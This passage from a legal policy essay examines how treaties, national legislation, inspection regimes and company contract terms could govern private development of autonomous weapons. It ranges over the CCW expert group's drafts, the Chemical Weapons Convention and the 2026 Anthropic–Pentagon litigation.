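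The Mine Ban Convention refers more vaguely to persons "under its jurisdiction or control". International law generally allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, but it is less clear whether this phrase requires it to. "Control" covers places where a state holds power without legal title, such as occupied territory. The control must be the state's, so a parent company's control over a foreign subsidiary does not bring the subsidiary within the clause.

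This gap matters because companies can operate through foreign subsidiaries. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ treated a company incorporated in Canada as Canadian, although most of its shareholders were Belgian. A government that wants to regulate foreign subsidiaries has to claim wider authority, and other governments may resist. The United States, for example, applies its Cuba embargo to foreign companies that Americans own or control. In 1996 the EU responded with a law forbidding European companies to comply.

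### Two looser designs

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activity in space and lets each government decide how to provide it. The treaty does not require states to make anything a crime. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well.

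The Outer Space Treaty gives states latitude in their methods. But unlike the general rules on state responsibility, Article VI makes a state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including private ones, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying that a company acted alone.

Authorisation still depends on enforcement. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case, but by then the satellites were in orbit. One advantage of licensing military AI over simply banning it is that supervision could continue as the software changed. But licensing would be harder to enforce than it is in space, where a company needs a rocket and a launch site that outsiders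 can see.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, gives governments more freedom. Its obligations apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party declares whether it will apply those obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and can change that declaration later. Two parties could therefore treat the same company differently and both comply with the convention.

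Article 3 also excludes matters of national defence, so the convention might cover a company's recruitment software but not its targeting software. Negotiators probably included the opt-in for private actors to get governments with different views on regulation to sign. The opt-in would be a poor model for an arms ban, because a manufacturer could look for the party with the weakest declaration.

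### The expert group's text

As of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS text contained clauses on manufacturing, design and preventing violations. None of them mentioned companies.

The first clause covered manufacturing, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer, but not development or assistance. It also applied to few weapons, because it covered only those that cannot comply with the laws of war. A drone that hunts people might be lawful against an isolated trench but unlawful in a town, and its manufacturer could argue that the clause did not apply because the drone has a lawful use. Human Rights Watch similarly objected that the prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked for specific bans on systems that target people and on those that inherently lack meaningful human control.

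Under the design clause, the text's prohibitions and requirements "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. This clause came closest to addressing engineers' daily work, but it did not specify who had to take the rules into account.

The clause on preventing violations resembled an article in the CCW's landmine protocol, as amended in 1996. That article requires "legislative and other measures", including penal sanctions against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. The December text dropped the references to legislation and penalties. It also required states to suppress "violations of international law" by persons under their jurisdiction, rather than activities prohibited to states. This wording is a serious weakness because the manufacturing clause addressed only states. A private company that built a prohibited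 weapon would not have violated international law, and its government could argue that there was nothing to suppress.

The text could be read more generously, so that a government that knowingly tolerates such a factory has failed to refrain from manufacturing. But a treaty intended to cover private factories should not have to rely on that reading. The omission seems to have attracted little attention. When the Stop Killer Robots campaign commented on this part of the text in March, in *Box V* (2026), it concentrated on human chains of command and operators' understanding of the weapons, not on manufacturers.

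On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. Two days later the chair of the UN expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision without the manufacturing clause. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would dilute existing obligations. He therefore removed the clause and left the subject for possible future negotiations.

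At least ten delegations regretted or questioned the deletion, according to the morning and afternoon UN transcripts. Cuba said the clause had majority support in the room. New Zealand thought that less prescriptive wording could have kept its substance. Germany accepted the compromise but stated for the record that manufacturing, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer remained an integral part of future negotiations.

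The clause on preventing violations had also become narrower. In the 3 September draft it concerned violations "relating to the use" of autonomous weapons under a state's jurisdiction, and the separate reference to persons had gone. A company that only builds weapons does not use them. Several governments wanted further changes:

- The United States proposed limiting the duty to violations of each state's own obligations, because states have joined different treaties.
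- Türkiye wanted the duty to apply only on a state's territory and called jurisdiction a more contested concept. This would leave out citizens and companies working abroad.
- Israel asked for the word "appropriate" to return before "measures", which would give governments more discretion.
- South Korea suggested referring only to states' "use" of the weapons and deleting the rest of the phrase, which would probably exclude private conduct altogether.

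India proposed adding a measure to prevent "diversion, theft or illicit acquisition", which could have encouraged governments to check manufacturers' customers. Russia wanted to delete the design clause as redundant. Brazil replied that the point appeared nowhere else in the text and that design was the most critical phase. Pakistan added that delegations could tolerate a little redundancy.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates finished the wording at an evening meeting, and the transcripts of the daytime debate do not show which of these proposals succeeded. The final wording appears to omit the manufacturing clause. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that the chair's summary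 of the agreed elements did not mention manufacture or transfer, and that Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted.

Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", according to a United Nations transcript. It added that the report should not be read as requiring companies or governments to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Türkiye has a clear commercial interest in this position because it has a large private drone industry, including the manufacturer Baykar.

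The statement does not bind other governments, and the report is not a treaty. But if the group's text becomes a protocol, lawyers may cite the statement as evidence of what the drafters intended, although one state's view would carry limited weight. Türkiye could also use the consensus rule to insist on similar wording in the protocol. The word "legitimate" leaves some room for a ban, since a government could hardly call work on a prohibited weapon legitimate. The protection for source code is harder to reconcile with a ban, because an inspector might need the code to tell whether a drone can attack without an operator.

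The expert group could restore a manufacturing clause in 2027 or 2028, but Løvold reports that the legal status of the instrument it is to draft is unsettled.

### The campaign's proposal and the dual-use problem

The coalition then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had proposed a much broader treaty in 2019, which Docherty explains in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020). The treaty would ban the development, production and use of weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It would also ban weapons that select people as targets, even if a human remained in control. Governments would have to pass national legislation with penal sanctions for violations, which the expert group's text did not require.

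The proposal tries to protect ordinary research. Under its test, a treaty would ban research and development only if the work met one of two conditions:

- the technology "could be used exclusively for fully autonomous weapons"; or
- the developer explicitly intended it for use in such weapons.

Civilian technology would remain legal, as would military systems that are not weapons, such as an autonomous supply truck. But a company could not build dual-use technology into a weapon that lacked meaningful human control.

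This is a sensible place to draw the line, but each condition has a weakness. Almost no software is useful only for autonomous weapons. Code that finds people in drone footage can help locate earthquake survivors, and navigation without a radio link is useful in mines and tunnels. Most cases would therefore depend on intention. If the test requires explicit intention, a careful company can avoid writing it down and describe its project as "situational awareness". A broader test might threaten researchers who have no connection with weapons.

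The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar difficulty with the "general purpose criterion". A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a textile firm can buy thiodiglycol, the chemical that Frans van Anraat sold to Iraq, to make dyes. But if a firm with one small workshop ordered a thousand tonnes, the quantity would cast doubt on that purpose.

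AI models offer no equally simple measure, since the same copy can be used in a classroom or by an army. Negotiators could list other evidence of purpose, such as training on images of soldiers, tests with live munitions, or work to run a model on a drone without a data link. None would be conclusive, because many could also point to a weapon that a human controls. Together they would make it harder for a company to rely on a harmless project description.

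### Case B: the subsidiary

In case B, the contractor's subsidiary builds the weapon in a state that never joined the treaty, using money and perhaps designs from the parent company. Suppose first that states had made the expert group's December text a binding protocol.

The home state would probably have no duty to intervene. It is not manufacturing the weapon, and the subsidiary is a foreign company on foreign territory. The parent is under the home state's jurisdiction, but the text does not prohibit assistance, and sending money to a subsidiary does not violate international law. Sending designs does not clearly count as transferring a weapon either. The September draft would give the home state even less reason to act, because it covered only use. That would change under the December text if the parent knowingly helped someone use the drones to attack civilians, because complicity in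 a war crime violates international law.

Under the campaign's proposal, the outcome would depend on where the weapon was designed. If engineers in the home state designed it, they developed it there, which would be a crime under the national law that the treaty requires, wherever the factory was. If the parent company supplied only money, prosecutors would need an offence of assistance. The proposal's core bans do not include one, although Human Rights Watch cites the assistance clauses of earlier treaties as precedents. If negotiators copied those clauses, the parent could be guilty of helping to produce the weapon even though production was legal where it took place.

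The parent might respond by moving its designers abroad. A nationality rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would still cover any who are citizens of the home state, and a law like Britain's would cover the parent's own conduct in any country. Neither would apply to foreign engineers working for the subsidiary with locally raised money. The home state could not close the factory, but it could prosecute the parent, refuse export licences for designs and components, and cut off funds.

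### Case C: the model supplier

In case C, a weapons maker builds a supplier's general-purpose AI model into a system that selects and attacks people. A model without a weapon does not meet the expert group's definition, so under the group's December text the supplier would not be manufacturing a prohibited system. The supplier's home state would have no clear duty to regulate it, even if the supplier had agreed to the project. The design clause might apply if the supplier's staff helped to design the targeting function, but it carried no penalty.

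Under the campaign's proposal, the outcome would depend on what the supplier did and knew.

If the supplier agreed to the project and adapted the model to pick out people for attack, its work would meet the test of explicit intention, and national law should make that work a crime. The case would be harder if the supplier knowingly sold the same access that it sells to everyone. It would have developed nothing for the weapon, so a conviction would probably depend on an offence of assistance, as in case B.

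A supplier that only suspected the truth would probably not have the explicit intention that the test requires. A legislature could set a stricter standard and punish a company that deliberately avoided finding out. It could also require suppliers to ask military customers what they were building, which would be easier to enforce than a criminal law based on what a supplier suspected.

Under the campaign's test, a supplier that did not know what its customer was doing should not be guilty, and the weapons maker would be responsible for the finished system. The supplier's position would change once it found out. A company that runs the model on its own servers can end the customer's access, and a prosecutor could treat a decision to keep providing it as knowing assistance if national law made that an offence. If the customer had downloaded a copy, the supplier could stop updates and support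 but could not take the model back.

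## What an agreement can require a legislature to enact

The outcomes in cases B and C depended on what national law made a crime. Governments negotiate treaties, but legislatures usually write the criminal law, and a parliament may dislike what its government has agreed to. International law determines what a treaty obliges a state to enact. If the legislature refuses, the country's constitution determines what its courts and officials can do without a statute.

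### If the legislature refuses

A treaty can require a state to impose criminal penalties, collect information from companies, and let foreign inspectors into their factories. If a state ratifies a ban and its parliament then rejects the law that the ban requires, the state has violated the treaty, even if the government supported the bill.

If a country violates the treaty by failing to pass the required law, a company there can build the weapon without risking prosecution under the ban until the parliament acts. No international court can add an offence to a country's criminal code. In the meantime, officials would have to rely on existing powers, such as export licensing.

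If a legislature refuses to pass the required statute before ratification, the state does not violate the treaty, because it is not yet a party. Cautious governments therefore wait for the statute before they ratify. Britain's Parliament banned cluster munitions in March 2010, and the government ratified the Convention on Cluster Munitions that May.

A legislature may also accept only part of a treaty. Some treaties let a state join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a clause for that state alone. The landmine and cluster munitions conventions allow no reservations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows none to its articles. Negotiators could also prohibit reservations to a ban on autonomous weapons, but states whose parliaments object to a single clause, such as one requiring inspections, might then refuse to join.

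### Britain and the Netherlands

British ministers make treaties, but a treaty does not change British law until Parliament passes an Act. The courts apply this rule strictly. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed the claims, partly because Parliament had never made the treaty the council operated under part of English law.

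Parliament also has some control over ratification. Under a 2010 Act, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification by repeatedly voting against it. If the Commons did not object and Parliament never passed a criminal statute, Britain would be a party to the ban, but a British drone company could lawfully ignore it.

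Dutch law gives some treaty provisions immediate effect. The government generally needs parliament's approval before it ratifies a treaty. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the constitution, a provision whose content can bind everyone then takes effect once it is published, and courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with it. In 1986 the Dutch Supreme Court applied this rule in a dispute between the national railway and trade unions, holding that workers could rely directly on the right to strike in a treaty, the European Social Charter.

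In the Netherlands, the wording of a ban would affect how easily a judge could apply it to a company. A judge could apply "no person may develop" more easily than "each State Party undertakes to prohibit", which leaves the legislature to enact the prohibition. Prosecutors would still need a criminal statute, but a civil court might order the company to stop or refuse to enforce its contract.

### Treaties in American law

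The US president negotiates a treaty and then needs the "advice and consent" of two-thirds of the senators present before ratifying it. The House of Representatives has no vote. A statute to implement the treaty needs a majority in both chambers and usually the support of sixty senators to end debate. Because these votes are separate, the United States can join a treaty without having the laws to carry it out.

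The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties from those that are not. Courts can apply a self-executing treaty directly, while any other treaty is a promise that the government will act, which courts can't apply until Congress passes a statute. The Senate often attaches a declaration that a treaty is not self-executing. Lawyers generally agree that no treaty can create a federal crime by itself, so a ban with prison sentences would need a statute even if the treaty were self-executing.

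Four Supreme Court decisions show what Congress could put in that statute and what would happen without it.

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) concerned migratory birds. Congress had restricted hunting them in 1913, and two lower federal courts held that it had intruded on the powers of the individual states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri sued a federal game warden, Ray Holland, to stop him enforcing the law. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Holland because the treaty was valid, and Congress could therefore pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if it could not have passed them otherwise.

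An American state therefore could not defeat a federal ban on building autonomous weapons by arguing that manufacturing is a local matter. Congress might not need the precedent to regulate arms companies, because its power over interstate and foreign commerce already covers most of what they do. The precedent would matter more for regulating someone who built a single weapon at home and sold nothing.

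In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court limited what a treaty can authorise. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an air force sergeant, at an American base in England. Under an agreement with Britain, a US court martial tried her without a jury and convicted her of murder. The Court considered her case with that of Dorothy Smith, who had killed her husband, an army officer, in Japan. Six of the eight justices who took part held that the military could not try civilian wives for capital crimes in peacetime. Four of the six also wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution.

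A treaty banning military AI could not give inspectors a right to search a private laboratory without a warrant if the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, required one. Free speech protections could also limit what the treaty can require. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A statute against publishing targeting software would therefore face a free-speech challenge, unlike a statute against selling armed drones.

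*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the clearest American example of what happens when Congress does not pass a law to carry out a treaty obligation. Police in Houston arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder in 1993 but never told him that he could ask his consulate for help, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of Medellín and fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply.

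In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) nor an order from the president bound Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments. The majority read this as a promise of future political action, which judges could not enforce until Congress passed a law. The president could not turn the promise into domestic law alone. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The ICJ later found that the execution had violated one of its orders.

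Arms treaties use wording such as "each party undertakes." If the United States ratified a ban in which each party "undertakes" to stop private production, and Congress then passed no law to implement it, a judge would probably refuse to apply the ban to a drone company. The president could cancel Pentagon programmes and refuse export licences under existing statutes, but could not make the company's work a crime.

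The last of the four, *Bond v. United States* (2014), concerned the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online and spread them on the friend's car, letterbox and front door at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

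In *Bond v. United States*, all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six read the statute narrowly, reasoning that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to turn local assaults into chemical weapons crimes. The other three thought the statute did cover Bond and was unconstitutional in her case. The majority left *Missouri v. Holland* in place without endorsing it, so its future is a little uncertain. *Bond* would probably not help a defence contractor, because the case arose from a quarrel between friends and not from weapons manufacturing. But if Congress wanted a ban to cover amateurs as well as manufacturers, it would be wise to say so in the statute.

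### The chemical industry as a working example

The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before the convention entered into force. The Senate attached 28 conditions, many of them instructions to the president on how to implement it. One required a search warrant whenever a company refused to admit international inspectors. Another prevented inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

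Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention did not by itself oblige any American company to report anything. Declarations about the chemical industry were due in May 1997, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its rules for companies at the end of 1999, and inspections of commercial plants began in 2000. For about three years, the United States failed to meet duties it expected of other parties.

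The Act made it a crime for any person, including a corporation, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. A court can impose a prison sentence of any length, and if the crime kills someone, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. The Act also applies to US nationals abroad.

The convention affects most chemical companies through the duty to declare what they make and use, rather than through that offence. It sorts chemicals into schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. A plant that produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient in the van Anraat case, must declare it. For phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics, the threshold is 30 tonnes produced a year.

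The Commerce Department collects the declarations, and the government passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect. A plant that handles thiodiglycol gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to four days. A phosgene plant gets five days' notice of a visit that normally lasts one day. US officials escort the inspectors, who compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration.

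If the company refuses entry, the US government must ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant, which the government can get without evidence of a crime. The rule is stricter for a challenge inspection, in which one state party asks the OPCW to search a suspicious site in another at short notice. If the owner objects, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and a foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

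The convention and the Act also protect trade secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, a company can cover unrelated equipment and put away sensitive papers, as long as inspectors see enough to answer their question. An official who deliberately leaks a company's confidential information risks five years in prison. If a company loses valuable property because of an inspector's actions, it can seek compensation from the US government.

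Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. That power is hard to reconcile with the convention, which gives states no general right to turn inspectors away. Arms control specialists warned that other governments would copy both this exception and the restriction on samples. When a treaty requires a legislature to accept inspections, the legislature can still weaken them in the law it passes.

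The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, and the pandemic reduced the number for several years afterwards. About 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection, so at the 2019 rate inspectors would visit the average site about once every twenty years, though they visit the riskiest plants far more often. The system works mainly by making it an offence for a company to file a false declaration and by creating some chance that inspectors will discover it.

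### What inspectors could check at an AI developer

A legislature could copy much of this system for military AI, but deciding what companies should declare and what inspectors should look at would be harder.

| At a chemical plant | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly amounts of listed chemicals | Military customers, weapons projects and training data showing soldiers or military vehicles | No quantity separates civilian work from military work |
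| Production sites | Offices, data centres and test ranges | Staff can copy software to another site in minutes |
| Samples from the equipment | Tests on a copy of the model or drone | The developer could hand over a different version |
| Managed access to the plant | Supervised reading of source code | The code is a trade secret and could reveal a weapon's weaknesses |

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that proving a human-controlled drone has no hidden autonomous setting is "virtually impossible", and that states would consider the necessary search far too intrusive. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban.

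They therefore propose checking each attack afterwards, in five steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands given and the identities of the operator and commander.
2. A tamper-proof device computes a hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. It stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. A similar device on the weapon records when it fired and receives the code from the console.
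4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the attack itself.
5. If someone alleges that a machine chose the target, the state produces the original record and the inspectors check it against the code.

The design is clever because it lets a state prove its compliance without disclosing its software, but it has gaps. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys the device on board, so only the console's half of the evidence survives. A record can show that an operator pressed a button without showing that the operator made a real decision. The gap is larger for private developers, because a company that builds a weapon but never fires it in combat creates no attack records.

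Other parts of their proposal would affect developers more. National law would impose penalties for developing or testing the weapons, states would declare the programmes they were ending, and soldiers and citizens would have a duty to refuse to take part and to report violations. Engineers' reports may be the most practical evidence, since engineers know what the customer asked for. Gubrud and Altmann also argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. That argument is more convincing for a swarm designed to attack warships than for a small drone that a company can test in a warehouse or a computer simulation.

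Newer work on verification concentrates on the chips that train large AI models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that AI chips occasionally store a trace of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the traces on a sample of chips matched the log. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre.

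Such a system might help with the supplier in case C, whose general-purpose model needs thousands of specialised chips. It would reveal how much computing power the supplier used and perhaps what data, but not what a customer later attached the model to. It would be nearly useless against a small program that recognises people in a drone's camera feed, because a developer can train one on a few ordinary graphics cards.

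An inspection system for military AI would therefore have to rely more on contracts, customer records, test ranges and witnesses than on the software. A statute could protect employees who report violations, let judges approve searches and require developers to keep the relevant records. The system would catch a careless company more easily than one determined to hide violations, as is also true of chemical weapons inspections.

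### The American defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 version in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The bill then stalled on 14 July, when a motion to open debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the committee's version and the House's. The negotiated text still needed final approval, and it includes sections on autonomy in unmanned ships and on data security for AI systems (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year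 2027*, 2026). The provisions below come from the Senate committee's June text, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

The June text of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" with appropriate human oversight. The defence secretary would have to ensure that operators could exercise judgement over autonomous weapons and, where the design allowed, stop them. Officials would review each weapon before development and before deployment. Another section would require a clear human chain of command for every use of force. All these duties would fall on the Pentagon.

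The text also requires the military to operate autonomous weapons in line with "applicable treaties". If the United States joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, this phrase would reinforce the Pentagon's duty to follow it, with no need for a new defence bill. The phrase would not make anything a crime or affect a company building weapons for a foreign customer.

A ban might also cover weapons that the bill does not treat as autonomous. The bill's definition excludes a weapon whose only autonomous feature is guidance towards a "target class" that a human chose before launch, so an operator could apparently choose "tanks" and let a drone find one. Under the CCW expert group's definition, that drone would probably be autonomous, because the machine selects the particular tank. If the United States joined a treaty that used the group's definition, Congress would have to amend its own.

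Private companies appear in the June text as contractors:

- Large AI contractors would have to report their security practices and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of an acute national security risk. The rule would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that had spent $1 billion on AI research in three years, or that used a model from a company that had.
- Suppliers of AI that produces text or images would have to identify the sources behind its answers.
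- Companies selling products that use AI would have to list the models, training data and hardware behind them, and be able to supply an updated list within 48 hours.

The required list of models, data and hardware is close to the declaration a treaty might call for, and suggests that senators think AI companies can produce one. But a company could avoid all three duties by not doing business with the Pentagon, and none of the duties would stop it from developing an autonomous weapon.

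The wording on human judgement has weaknesses even as a rule for the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from an existing Pentagon directive and has lacked a clear definition. The committee tried to fix this by requiring supervision, fail-safe controls and records. But the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

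The committee's text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced proposals. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, while the committee's text would ban AI only from decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

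The American debate is mostly about how the Pentagon should use AI. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which calls for stronger rules in the defence bill, also directs its recommendations at the Pentagon. Congress could probably use its commerce power to ban private development of military AI now, without waiting for a treaty. The bill's June text contains no such ban.

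### The European Union and the Dutch parliament

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates private companies directly, but Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private weapons makers as well as ministries. EU lawmakers justified it partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

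A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still follow the Act, because the system's purpose is not exclusively military. The supplier in case C would therefore have duties under the Act for its general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. Those duties would not prevent a customer from building the model into a weapon. The military exclusion leaves each member state free to pass its own ban, and a treaty could require member states to do so.

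In 2019 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a resolution asking its government to work for binding international rules on new weapons, including autonomous ones. The resolution put political pressure on ministers but did not create an offence or restrict any company.

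## What company policies and government contracts can do without a treaty

Where national law contains no ban, a company decides for itself which military work to refuse. It can adopt self-imposed limits, which are rules about its products or customers that no law requires. How much such a limit achieves depends largely on where the company puts it.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | If the customer is the state |
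|---|---|---|---|
| A public pledge | The company, at any time | Nobody directly, though staff and investors can apply pressure | The state can offer work and wait for the company to change its mind |
| A contract term | Both parties together, or either one at renewal | The company, by suing or ending the service | The state can reject the term, buy elsewhere or use its legal powers against the supplier |
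| The software, such as a model trained to refuse some requests | Whoever controls the model | The safeguard works without a court, but can fail | The state can demand a version without it |
| National law, for comparison | The legislature | Prosecutors, licensing officials and courts | The law binds the state too, if the legislature wrote it that way |

A contract term is legally binding, but only on the parties. If the Pentagon broke one, the supplier would normally have to sue for money in a special federal court. An American judge would be very unlikely to halt a military operation because it violated a software licence.

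### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Maven continued with other contractors, such as the data-analysis company Palantir.

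On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. Google needed nobody's permission, and no customer or government could have sued to stop the change. The pledge had lasted almost seven years, during which Google still sold cloud computing to the Pentagon.

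Google's replacement principles still mention "widely accepted principles of international law". If most states joined a ban on autonomous weapons, employees could argue that the phrase now covered such weapons. The company could still disagree or delete the phrase.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic used a contract to limit how the US government could use its AI model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, calls the policy "a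 purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

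On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Hegseth might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they treated Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable.

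Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft contract.

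### What each court decided

Congress has given the Pentagon two powers to exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, and Hegseth used both. One comes from a 2011 provision, now section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, and the other from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal district court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

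| Date in 2026 | Court | Legal question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Whether to suspend the government's measures until a final judgment | Suspended |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Whether to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act until a final judgment | Not suspended |
| 27 August | California district court | Whether Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation were lawful | Mostly for Anthropic |
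| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Whether the exclusion under the 2018 Act violated that Act or the Constitution | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by blacklisting the company without notice or a chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and held that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

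Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling protected the company from punishment beyond the loss of its contract, but gave it no right to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The Northern District of California described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The case in Washington concerned a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the Defense Department's supply chain under the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit reviewed that decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. In April the court had said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but refused to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to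 one company against the risk of courts interfering in military procurement during a war.

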